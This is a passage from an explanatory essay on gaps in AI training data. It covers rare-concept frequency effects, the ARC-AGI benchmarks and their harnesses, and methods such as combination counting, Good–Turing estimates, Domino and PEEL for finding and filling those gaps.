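This supports broad training, but it also means that adding more pictures of the same kind would not have helped. The conclusion may be too firm, because the networks in these experiments were weak and ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways besides diversity. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), which discusses the experiments, still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

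It is also unclear what robustness means for a model trained on much of the web. Some of the tests use sketches and artworks, which are unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs but common online. If CLIP recognises a sketch of a dog, it may have learned to recognise dogs in general, or its training data may have included thousands of sketches of dogs.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a model trained on 200 million web pictures minus the 50 million most similar to a set of standard tests. The model did far worse on those tests. Removing a random quarter of the pictures would probably have mattered much less. A good part of the benefit of web training therefore seems to come from filling coverage gaps, and less of it from learning to handle cases the data doesn't cover.

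### What a rare concept costs

If coverage still matters, a model should do worse on things that are rare on the web. Udandarao and colleagues checked this with 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish", "abbey" and "brushing teeth", taken from 27 standard tests. They counted how often each concept appeared in five web collections of up to 400 million pictures. A picture counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the image. They compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

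Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. For accuracy, this means:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

The numbers a and b depend on the model and the test. Multiplying the number of examples by ten adds 1 to the logarithm, so accuracy is b points lower for a concept that is ten times rarer and 2b points lower for one that is a hundred times rarer. The table uses an invented value of 10 points for b.

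| Examples of the concept | Accuracy | Extra examples needed for 10 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 900 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 90,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 900,000 |

Udandarao and colleagues stress how inefficiently accuracy improves with data, since each equal gain takes ten times as much data as the one before. But by the same formula, rare concepts need the fewest additional pictures to improve. Nine hundred well-chosen pictures would raise accuracy on the rarest concept in the table as much as 900,000 would on the most common one. However, it is hard to know which concepts need more pictures.

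Collecting ten times as much of everything is a poor substitute. Accuracy would rise by the same 10 points on every concept in the table, so the gap between rare and common concepts would remain. Errors would fall from 70% to 60% on the rarest concept and from 40% to 30% on the most common. If people used the model equally often for both, the rare concept's share of the errors would rise from 64% to 67%. The fourth step of the argument would then hold in a mild form, even though the model had improved on every concept and the dataset left nothing out completely.

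Developers also cannot keep increasing the amount of web data tenfold. Sutskever told Patel that pre-training data is "very clearly finite", and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

The study compares different concepts, so it doesn't directly show what happens when one concept gets more examples. Rare things may also be harder to recognise. A wormsnake looks much like other small brown snakes, whatever the size of the dataset. To try to rule out some other explanations, Udandarao and colleagues removed the pictures most similar to the tests, and separately examined models trained on 30 million artificial pictures with a very different mix of concepts. The straight line appeared in both cases. Frequency is probably a cause, although difficulty may account for part of the slope.

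More than two thirds of the concepts were almost negligibly rare relative to the size of the collections. The collections also tended to lack the same concepts. The correlation between their concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though their makers had selected pictures in quite different ways. Liu and He's network could easily tell such collections apart, but a concept that is rare in all of them would still be rare if they were merged.

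The team tested the rarest concepts directly by gathering 130,000 pictures of 290 of them, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on these pictures than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points.

The same test also provides the best evidence that broad training can narrow the gaps. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was closing. On DollarStreet's household objects, an extra ImageNet point had come with only 0.53. Scale may therefore help more with rare species and drinks than with ordinary objects in poorer countries, possibly because the pictures of rare concepts also came from the web and so can't include anything the web lacks. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

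The same unevenness probably affects less-used languages. When Fang and colleagues recovered the captions of ImageNet's Flickr pictures, they found 127 languages, but about 90% of the captions were in English. YFCC-15M includes only pictures with English titles or descriptions, so other languages are missing by design. Neither team measured accuracy by language, and the logarithmic rule may not apply to languages, because a model might apply what it learned in one language to another. The usual tests can also miss such a weakness, as they did with the fine-tuned legal model.

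Language models have gaps in their factual knowledge too. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (November 2026) reported results from a test that measures how well models recall facts and how often they make them up. The best score was 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The test's makers had removed questions that models already answered well, so a model with this score could still do well on everyday questions. But the result shows that people who look for gaps can still find many in a model trained on much of the web.

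### Choosing tasks again

Pre-training lets developers avoid most decisions about which subjects to include, although they still make some through the filters described earlier. Reinforcement learning requires those decisions again. Usually, a program grades only the finished attempt, even if it took thousands of steps, and training then makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. Somebody has to choose each task and supply a way to check the answer.

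Checking the result is easy for a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass certain tests, but much harder for a letter of condolence. Training tasks are subject to the same selection bias as photographs. In the notation used earlier, s now equals 1 only if somebody thought of the task, could grade it automatically and considered it worth the expense.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, similarly argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that today's reasoning models can automate work in a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on their answers. Setting up that feedback is expensive, so the foundation expects companies to start where they can make money. If so, the gaps will lie in work that is hard to grade or brings in little revenue, even if the training data includes a great deal about it.

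Sutskever suspects that companies choose training tasks with public tests in mind, which would narrow the selection further. But he thinks the choice of tasks is a problem only in combination with a second weakness: models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two competitive programming students. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

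Patel saw two possible responses. Developers could add many more kinds of task, so that a model also practises building good applications, or they could look for a training method that carries lessons from one task to others. The first would fill gaps one at a time, while the second would make many of them harmless. Patel also questioned whether pre-training really differs from the first student's practice, since it might supply the 10,000 hours for a huge number of subjects at once without much generalisation between them. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pre-training data, and that its mistakes may occur because those data happened to offer little support.

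Neither offered measurements. Training on one kind of task can help with others. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, practice on reasoning problems improved a model's broad knowledge. But that model learned from worked answers rather than rewards, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

If companies train with public tests in mind, their models should do worse when the questions are private. A change to a well-known ranking gives a rough idea of whether this happens. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, revised its main index so that 60% of it depends on private tests or unpublished answers. The best model then led the best open-weight model by 12 points instead of 3. Open-weight models are ones whose parameters anyone can download, but the 12-point lead is over a model whose makers had not yet released them.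 Among models whose parameters were already available, the best scored 32 points, 26 behind the leader.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), takes this as a sign that private questions removed points developers had gained by optimising for public ones. That may be right, but the new index also gives much more weight to long practical tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those. A cleaner test would give the same models public and private questions of the same kind.

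One of the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0, is close to Patel's example of a programmer with good judgement. It contains 132 tasks from open-source projects, and the grade depends on whether the project's maintainers would accept the model's change. Working code can still fail, for example because it changes more than necessary or doesn't match the project's style. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most advanced models, scored 25.7%.

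Without scores for human programmers on the same tasks, it is hard to tell how much of the other 74.3% is due to strict grading. But the test measures something that older coding tests left out, and its score gives developers something new to train for.

### Three rounds of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests show this process especially well because their makers keep trying to measure what current models can't do. François Chollet designed the first version, which appeared in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task is different, so memorising old answers should not help.

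ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks, and in 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its tasks took people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%, though ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that such entries run under strict limits on computing power. By February 2026, the best score by any system on ARC-AGI-2 was 84.6%.

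The foundation believes that part of this progress came from dense coverage of similar puzzles in training. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like those in the test, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that type are truly new to the model. The foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test represents colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompt included neither the test's name nor the colour code, but the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

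This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score. Thousands of people have discussed the public puzzles online, so a model could learn the colours even if nobody generated new tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 with a completely different format, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the first major change since 2019.

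| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the solver sees | A few pairs of grids | A game on a 64 by 64 grid |
| What the solver must work out | The rule that changes one grid into the other | How the game works and how to win it |
| How the solver responds | With a finished grid | With one move at a time |
| Time people need | About five minutes on average | Usually a few minutes, at most about 20 |
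| Score | Share of tasks solved | Levels completed, with a penalty for extra moves |
| Public and private tasks | About ten public for each private | 25 public and 110 private |

Nobody tells the solver the aim of a game or what the controls do. The designers also made the private games unlike the public ones, so that training on many copies of the public games would help less.

Each level of a game gets a score based on how many moves a typical successful human player needed:

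level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A model can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a model that plays the first three as well as a person and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

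When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model could get that score by finishing only the first level of every game, using about 3.7 times as many moves as a person. ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that two newer models scored lower that spring, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

The fall from 84.6% to 0.50% is less dramatic than it looks because the two scores measure different things, and the squared penalty lowers the scores of models that solve levels inefficiently. The designers could keep a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games does not mean that an average person would finish them all.

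### How GPT-6 Astra caught up

Some of the early failure came from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness made its GPT-5.6 Sol model look worse than it was. OpenAI's own harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed histories that grew too long. With that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard.

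On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's next model with two harnesses. The *Standard* harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The *Provider Adapter* also preserves the model's internal reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores at four settings for how long it reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
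|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the high setting, the same model gained 45 points when it could keep its reasoning, so its score with the Standard harness is lower partly because it lost that reasoning. Even so, 62.7% is a strong result, the same score a model would get if it finished every game using about 26% more moves than a person. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers can't use the software behind the 99.9% score, so the Standard result is fairer for comparing companies. EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two scores on 28 October.

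The gap that the test exposed in March had largely closed within six months. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years, and ARC-AGI-2 for less than one. This is what one would expect if gaps are fairly easy to close once someone has identified them, as seemed to be the case for the face recognition companies that Buolamwini and Gebru audited.

The scores can't show how Astra closed the gap. It may have become better at learning unfamiliar things in general, in which case it should also do better in areas that no test covers. ARC Prize points to the way Astra played, turning each new game into a set of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track them. That approach should work for many other games. But a developer could also train a model on many invented games in the same style, which the foundation's paper describes as a way to raise scores without improving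 anything else. The private games make this harder, but it is still possible because they share the public games' grid, controls and general design.

The foundation had already found that helping a model with some games can fail to help it with others. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. But the harness changed the software around the model, and the benefits of changing the model itself might carry over better.

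The series also supports the opposite view, because the best systems had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2 when scores fell to almost zero on the new format. Anyone relying on the older test could not have known how badly models would handle a simple game without instructions. Still, *ARC Prize 2025* says that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". People who search for weaknesses in this way will find some as long as any exist. Because the puzzles were chosen for being hard for models, they are a biased sample of what people can do, and a very low first score doesn't show how common such weaknesses are.

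A nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 also does not mean that the search is over. ARC Prize itself warns, according to Research & Development World, that the games are bounded and deterministic. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, and every game has a definite way to win. Neither is true for a nurse deciding which patient to see first, so a model's score gives little idea of how well it would advise her.

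## How to look for gaps nobody has named

ARC-AGI looks for weaknesses using tasks that its makers expected models to fail. Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis programs on groups of people they already suspected the programs treated differently. Both searches started from a good guess about where to look. Other methods replace part of that guess with counting, statistics, paid participants or automatic sorting. These methods differ mainly in how much the searcher must already know about what could be missing.

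### Counting combinations

Counting examples requires more prior knowledge than the other methods, but it doesn't require a model. If a dataset records the place and time of each photograph, a program can count the photographs for every combination of the two. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) treat a combination as a gap if it has fewer examples than a chosen threshold, and they suggest about 30, a rule of thumb from statistics.

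Suppose a dataset records three attributes of each photograph: region (Africa, Asia, Europe or the Americas), setting (indoors or outdoors) and time of day (day or night). A group counts as a gap if it has fewer than 25 photographs. The dataset has 200 photographs from Africa and 300 taken at night, so neither group looks like a problem, but only 12 photographs were taken in Africa at night.

A combination can leave an attribute open, as "Africa at night" leaves the setting open. Counting "open" as an option, region has five options and setting and time of day have three each, which makes 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 combinations. A computer can easily check 45, but 15 yes-or-no attributes give 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, because each can be yes, no or open.

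The search doesn't have to check every combination of conditions, because adding a condition can never increase the number of matches. If the dataset has 12 photographs of Africa at night, it has at most 12 of Africa at night indoors, and at most 12 outdoors. So the search can start with the whole dataset, add one condition at a time, and stop adding to a combination once its count falls below 25. It reports "Africa at night" as a single gap and leaves out the two narrower ones.

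The search can also start with the most specific combinations and add up their counts to get the broader ones. Once a combination reaches 25, every broader combination that includes it must reach 25 too, so the search can skip those. Asudeh and colleagues' most reliable algorithm adds conditions until it finds a gap, then removes conditions until it has the broadest version of that gap. It can then skip every combination broader or narrower than that one. On a million Airbnb listings with 35 attributes, it found every gap involving at most two attributes in about ten seconds. A complete search can still be impractical, because the number of gaps may grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

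The team also examined criminal records of 6,889 people, published by the news organisation ProPublica, using a threshold of 10 people per group. Every sex, age band, race and marital status met the threshold on its own, but combinations of them produced 65 gaps, 19 of which involved only two attributes. For example, the data contained only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times. Somebody who knows the subject still has to review a list of gaps, because some combinations, such as pregnant men, are expected to be empty.

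To see whether gaps of this kind do harm, Asudeh and colleagues trained a simple model to predict who had reoffended. Its overall accuracy was 76%. When they removed all Hispanic women from the training data, the model was right for fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women in a separate test. Accuracy for these women rose as the team returned up to 80 other Hispanic women to the training data, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. The exact accuracy figures for Hispanic women are unreliable because, with only 20 in the test, each one changes the score by five percentage points.

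Gaps of the same size did different amounts of damage. The model scored 39% on women in the "other races" category when the team removed them from the training data, but 59% on men in that category when the team removed the men. A count can't predict this difference because it doesn't show how much a missing group differs from the groups that remain.

Counting can reveal gaps only in attributes that somebody recorded. Torralba and Efros found that nearly all the mugs in the images they looked at had the handle on the right. Counting those images by region, setting and time of day would not reveal this.

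### Estimating what the next example will be

A searcher who can't list the attributes that matter may still be able to tell whether two examples are of the same kind. That is enough for the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed as codebreakers during the Second World War:

share of future examples that will be of unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of examples

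If a collector has 10,000 photographs and 300 kinds of object appear in exactly one photograph each, the next photograph has about a 3% chance (300 / 10,000) of showing a kind that is not in the collection.

We can see why this works by removing one photograph from the collection and looking for its kind among the other 9,999. The kind will be missing only if that photograph was the sole example of it. This is true of 300 of the 10,000 photographs, so 3% of them would have shown a new kind to someone who had already collected the other 9,999. With a sample this large, chance should move the estimate by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

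The 3% is a share of future photographs, so it could represent ten fairly common missing kinds or thousands of very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how narrowly the collector defines a kind. If mugs with the handle on the left count as a separate kind from mugs with it on the right, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

The formula assumes that each photograph is an independent draw, which is often untrue. If every contributor uploads three pictures of each object, no kind appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, no matter how much is missing.

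Most importantly, the estimate covers only what the same collection process would find next, not the kinds that process excludes. For Saenko's Amazon photographs, it would predict how often the next product on Amazon is of a new kind, but an object that Amazon doesn't sell would never affect the count. Suppose that 10% of the objects a robot encounters are of kinds Amazon never photographs, and the rest follow Amazon's proportions. Unseen kinds then make up 0.9 × 3% + 10% = 12.7% of what the robot encounters, more than four times the 3% estimate.

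### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Counts and estimates concern only the data, so another approach is to look directly for the model's mistakes. Mistakes that a model makes with high confidence, called *unknown unknowns*, are the most dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to check them.

Checking random examples is a slow way to find gaps nobody has named. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a program that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains it. Suppose the program is right for 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 are hateful, and the program misses one of them. A person would have to read all 20,000 pages to find it, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged by the program.

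The researchers instead paid people online to find pages that the program would misclassify. Each person submitted a page and immediately saw how the program classified it. Trusted reviewers later decided whether the classification was correct. The largest payment, 50 cents, was for a page that the program had misclassified with complete confidence.

The rules took several attempts to get right. In an earlier version, players mostly sent in harmless pages that the program had flagged, because those were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the program was wrong. The team then split the two kinds of mistake into separate tasks, which let it reject irrelevant pages immediately.

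In the final version, the program had misclassified 27% of the pages that players submitted in the hate speech task, compared with 9% of a sample drawn evenly from all levels of the program's confidence. For a second program, which detected adult content, the figures were more than 25% and 16%. A quarter of the mistakes that players found were severe, meaning the program was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. Attenberg and colleagues also report that the mistakes formed coherent areas that the program missed, and were not just isolated oddities.

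These percentages count only the pages that somebody submitted or checked, and leave out the time players spent searching, so they don't show which method took less effort. They are also a poor guide to how often the program fails in ordinary use, because players deliberately chose difficult pages.

Players can search the whole web, so they can find kinds of pages that the company never collected. But they find only what they think to look for. Attenberg and colleagues mention real pages expressing hatred of dwarves and of data miners, which most people wouldn't think of first. A later paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, describes a method that helps workers search. It learns simple rules that approximate when the model is confident, then challenges workers with one rule at a time.

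### Deciding which examples to check

Developers often have a large pool of unlabelled examples but can check only some of them. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a search method for this situation that doesn't require access to the training data or the inside of the model.

"Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World" gives the example of a model that learned to tell dogs from cats using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly in these pictures, so the model may confidently call a white dog a cat. Its mistakes would then be concentrated among white dogs, so finding one would be a good reason to check similar pictures.

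The search takes all the examples to which the model confidently gave a particular label, such as "cat", and sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Each group gets a short description. The search then checks one example from each group, by asking a person for the right label, and uses the results to choose the next group. In a simplified form, it picks the group with the highest priority:

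priority = share of checks that found a mistake + √(2 × ln(total checks) / checks in this group)

The second term is large for groups that the search has hardly examined. Suppose 4 of 10 checks in group A found mistakes, and neither of 2 checks in group B did. The priorities are 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 for A and 0 + 1.58 = 1.58 for B, so the search goes to B, even though every known mistake is in A. If three more checks in B also find nothing, B's priority falls to 1.04, A's rises to 1.14, and the search returns to A. The full version also subtracts the cost of each check. It gives less weight to older results because each mistake the search finds leaves fewer to discover in that group.

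Lakkaraju and colleagues report that the method worked on models that judge the sentiment of texts, separate opinion from fact, and classify images. They say that for it to succeed, mistakes must cluster and the recorded features must be able to distinguish the clusters. If the features of the animal pictures didn't include colour, the search couldn't group the white dogs and would do no better than checking examples blindly. The method also only searches the pool, so if the pool contains no white dogs, it can't discover that the model fails on them.

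### Grouping mistakes automatically

Photographs don't come with a list of features like colour, so researchers developed methods that group them by general resemblance. They call a group of examples with something in common a *slice*, and they call the search for slices on which a model does badly *slice discovery*. For example, they would like such methods to catch a model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. The model tends to miss the patients who need the diagnosis, because they have not yet had a drain.

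Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use a method with three steps:

1. A network such as CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. It can do the same for phrases, which puts "a dog on a beach" close to pictures of dogs on beaches.
2. A statistical procedure looks for groups of pictures with similar lists, the same correct label and the same answer from the model. This makes it likely that a group contains one kind of mistake, such as birds that the model failed to notice.
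3. The method averages the lists in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common label. It then picks the phrase that best matches what is left. If the group contains birds indoors, subtracting the average bird should leave something close to "indoors".

To test whether Domino could find a model's weaknesses, the team built 1,235 test cases from ordinary photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a weakness planted in advance. In some cases, one type of example was rare. In others, the label was correlated with something irrelevant, or one group had many wrong labels. Domino found the planted group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

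With ordinary photographs, Domino ranked the right name for the group (or a synonym) first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%. But its grouping step did worse on correlations than simply sorting pictures by their correct label and the model's answer, an important limitation for anyone looking for shortcuts.

The method can also inherit blind spots from CLIP. Eyuboglu and colleagues ask whether it is less likely to identify groups that are underrepresented in CLIP's training data, but they didn't test this. They warn that a tool like Domino can give developers a false sense of security, and advise them to keep testing on representative data.

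### Whether the groups help people

A list of groups is useful only if somebody can work out what the members of each group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students and a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. For each set of 20 pictures they saw, the students described where they thought the network failed. The sets came from Domino, from another slice discovery method called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the network's mistakes.

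The researchers then gathered new pictures that matched each description and ran the network on them. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those pictures than on pictures of the same object in general.

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. The 73% doesn't contradict Domino's 36% in the earlier test, because that test required the method to find one particular planted weakness, while here any real weakness counted.

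Students found the automatic groups easier to describe than the random mistakes, but easily described groups were no more likely to reveal a real weakness. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the automatic groups.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the methods look for mistakes. Suppose a network detects 180 of 200 trains at stations, an accuracy of 90%, which may be better than its average. A slice discovery method may still put the 20 misses in one group, and anyone looking only at that group would conclude that the network can't recognise trains at stations. The only way to find out whether such a description is true is to test it on new pictures, including ones the network gets right.

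People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each automatic group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups. For 30%, all three descriptions differed.

The study leaves out 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers couldn't find 15 matching pictures to test them. This is a problem for anyone looking for coverage gaps, since descriptions of rare things are the hardest to check.

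### Asking a language model what went wrong

Researchers have begun to use language models to look for what a group of mistakes has in common, because these models can read far more descriptions of pictures than a person can. One version of Alavi's PEEL procedure compares pictures that a network got wrong, or nearly wrong, with training pictures that it got right most confidently. A second model describes both sets in words, and a statistical test picks out the concepts more common in one set. A language model then merges these into possible causes, such as "water in the background". PEEL then tests each cause with edits, as it does any other suspected shortcut.

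The procedure named the background and the watermark in the bird pictures, both shortcuts in UrbanCars, and gender in the celebrity faces. Alavi had decided in advance which keywords would count as correct. The procedure was right on four of five datasets under a lenient rule and on two under a strict one, and most of the difference was due to plurals. Five datasets is a small sample, and the shortcuts in several of them are well known, so the language model may have read about them during training.

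The procedure could also confirm false causes. Exchanging one background for another of the same type shouldn't matter, but the original statistical test accepted 10 of 30 such harmless changes as causes. When Alavi compared each suspected cause with a harmless change of the same type, none of the 30 were accepted, and all the causes confirmed in the first round were still confirmed. Alavi added this comparison after the first results, so it needs a fresh test.

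A weakness can also stay hidden because there are several others like it. In the experiment with eight artificial shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven together had more influence. A test that looked only for changed answers found nothing in three of five runs. PEEL, which measures how strongly the network favours an answer, found all eight. However, on a language task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the search through the network's mistakes confirmed only features of style.

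When PEEL doesn't know which answers are wrong, it can instead use pictures on which the network has low confidence or on which two copies, trained from different random seeds, disagree. In nine runs on datasets with exact edits, this led to the same confirmed causes. But a second copy costs money to train. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people who worked with machine learning, mostly at start-ups and other small organisations. Only the most technically advanced company trained several models on the same data and chose the best, and a start-up that worked with videos of dogs said it couldn't afford to.

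### Why a clean search is not proof

A household robot might fail to recognise mugs standing upside down in a sink. Counting will miss this gap unless somebody recorded which way up each mug was. The Good–Turing estimate won't reflect it if the photographs came from a shop that always shows mugs upright. A paid player might think of it, but might equally try broken mugs or mugs shaped like animals. Lakkaraju's search and Domino can find it only if the pool they examine contains upside-down mugs, and Domino needs enough of them to form a group. A language model that starts from the robot's mistakes can find it only if some of those mistakes involve such a mug.

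The robot may still fail in the sink even if all these searches find nothing. Better analysis of the training data can't settle whether it will, because Lin and colleagues proved that the same data can fit two accounts of which features are reliable.

PEEL produces an upper limit on the network's error rate that should hold with a stated probability. In the experiment with birds and watermarks, the limit was between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured error was under 2%. The limit applies only to the types of edit that the procedure tried, one at a time, so it doesn't cover a shortcut that nobody proposed or two familiar changes in the same picture.

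Checking a random sample of real use gives a broader guarantee, because nobody has to guess what might go wrong. If a developer checks n random inputs and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 checks with no mistakes found, that limit is 0.1%. At that rate, a system that handles a million inputs a day could still make 1,000 mistakes a day, possibly all on the same kind of input. The limit also assumes that the checkers know the right answers, and it stops applying when the system moves to a new hospital or country, or when people start using it differently.

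## How gaps are filled and how far that works

The obvious way to fill a gap is to collect examples of what is missing. In an early experiment with household objects, Richards and colleagues tried a version of this that needs little computation. They took a ViT (a newer type of image network) trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on pictures from DollarStreet, the collection of photos from homes in 54 countries. A network's earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer combines those numbers into a score for each category. The researchers then tested the network on other DollarStreet pictures and on GeoDE.

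| | DollarStreet, before | DollarStreet, after | GeoDE, before | GeoDE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| Largest gap between two regions, in points | 17.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

The gap shrank by 68% on DollarStreet and 66% on GeoDE. The paper's abstract gives "over two-thirds" for both, which is slightly too high for GeoDE. The network had not trained on any GeoDE pictures, so the GeoDE result suggests that the earlier layers already extracted much of what the network needed to recognise these objects in different regions, and that the last layer was using it badly.

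Part of the gain may come from the poor match between the datasets' category names. For DollarStreet's "toys", for example, the correct answer was ImageNet's "toy store". Retraining probably taught the network to answer "toy store" for pictures of toys, and GeoDE's scoring also accepts that answer. To separate this effect from that of better coverage, the team would have needed to retrain a second network on the same number of pictures from Europe alone. They did not do so in this experiment, but in their later experiment the gap roughly doubled as the share of Western pictures rose, which suggests that coverage also matters.

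The GeoDE scores cover only 20 of the dataset's 40 categories. The researchers also give no ImageNet score for the retrained network, so it is unclear whether filling this gap opened another.

### What data from elsewhere are worth

Photographing homes in dozens of countries is expensive, so developers often add data that somebody else has already collected. Those examples are usually worth less than their number suggests. Torralba and Efros worked out their figure of 0.26 PASCAL VOC cars for one LabelMe car by training detectors on growing numbers of cars from each collection and comparing how many it took to reach the same score:

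value of an outside example = native examples needed for a given score / outside examples needed for the same score

If 1,000 PASCAL VOC cars and about 3,850 LabelMe cars produce equally good detectors of PASCAL VOC's cars, each LabelMe car is worth 1,000 / 3,850, or 0.26, of a PASCAL VOC car. The table gives the value of a car from each collection on four of the tests.

| Source of the car | Tested on SUN09 | Tested on LabelMe | Tested on PASCAL VOC | Tested on ImageNet |
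|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| LabelMe | 0.41 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.28 |

Torralba and Efros estimated that a modest improvement would take about 50,000 LabelMe cars. Performance rises with the logarithm of the number of examples, so they assumed that a gain of perhaps 10 points would take ten times the 1,250 cars that PASCAL VOC already had, or 12,500. Each LabelMe car counts as only 0.26 of a PASCAL VOC car, which brings the number to 12,500 / 0.26 ≈ 48,000. A SUN09 car counts as 0.72, so about 17,400 of those would be enough, and the choice of source can therefore matter more than the number of examples.

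These rates date from 2011 and can't be assumed to hold for current models, which have usually trained on millions of pictures before a developer adds any. Newer evidence still supports the general point. Fang and colleagues found that the kind of pictures in CLIP's training data explained its robustness better than their number did. In Udandarao and colleagues' study, each equal gain in performance on a concept took ten times as many examples as the one before.

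An exchange rate is also an average over all the cars in the test. If LabelMe has no cars photographed from above, its value for such images may be close to zero, even if the average rate is good.

### Collecting what the model gets wrong

Developers can collect only examples that the current model fails on, instead of buying data in bulk. Torralba and Efros describe one such approach, suggested by Mark Everingham, which uses standard algorithms to find confusing counter-examples in a large unlabelled collection. They warn that the resulting dataset would be biased against existing algorithms.

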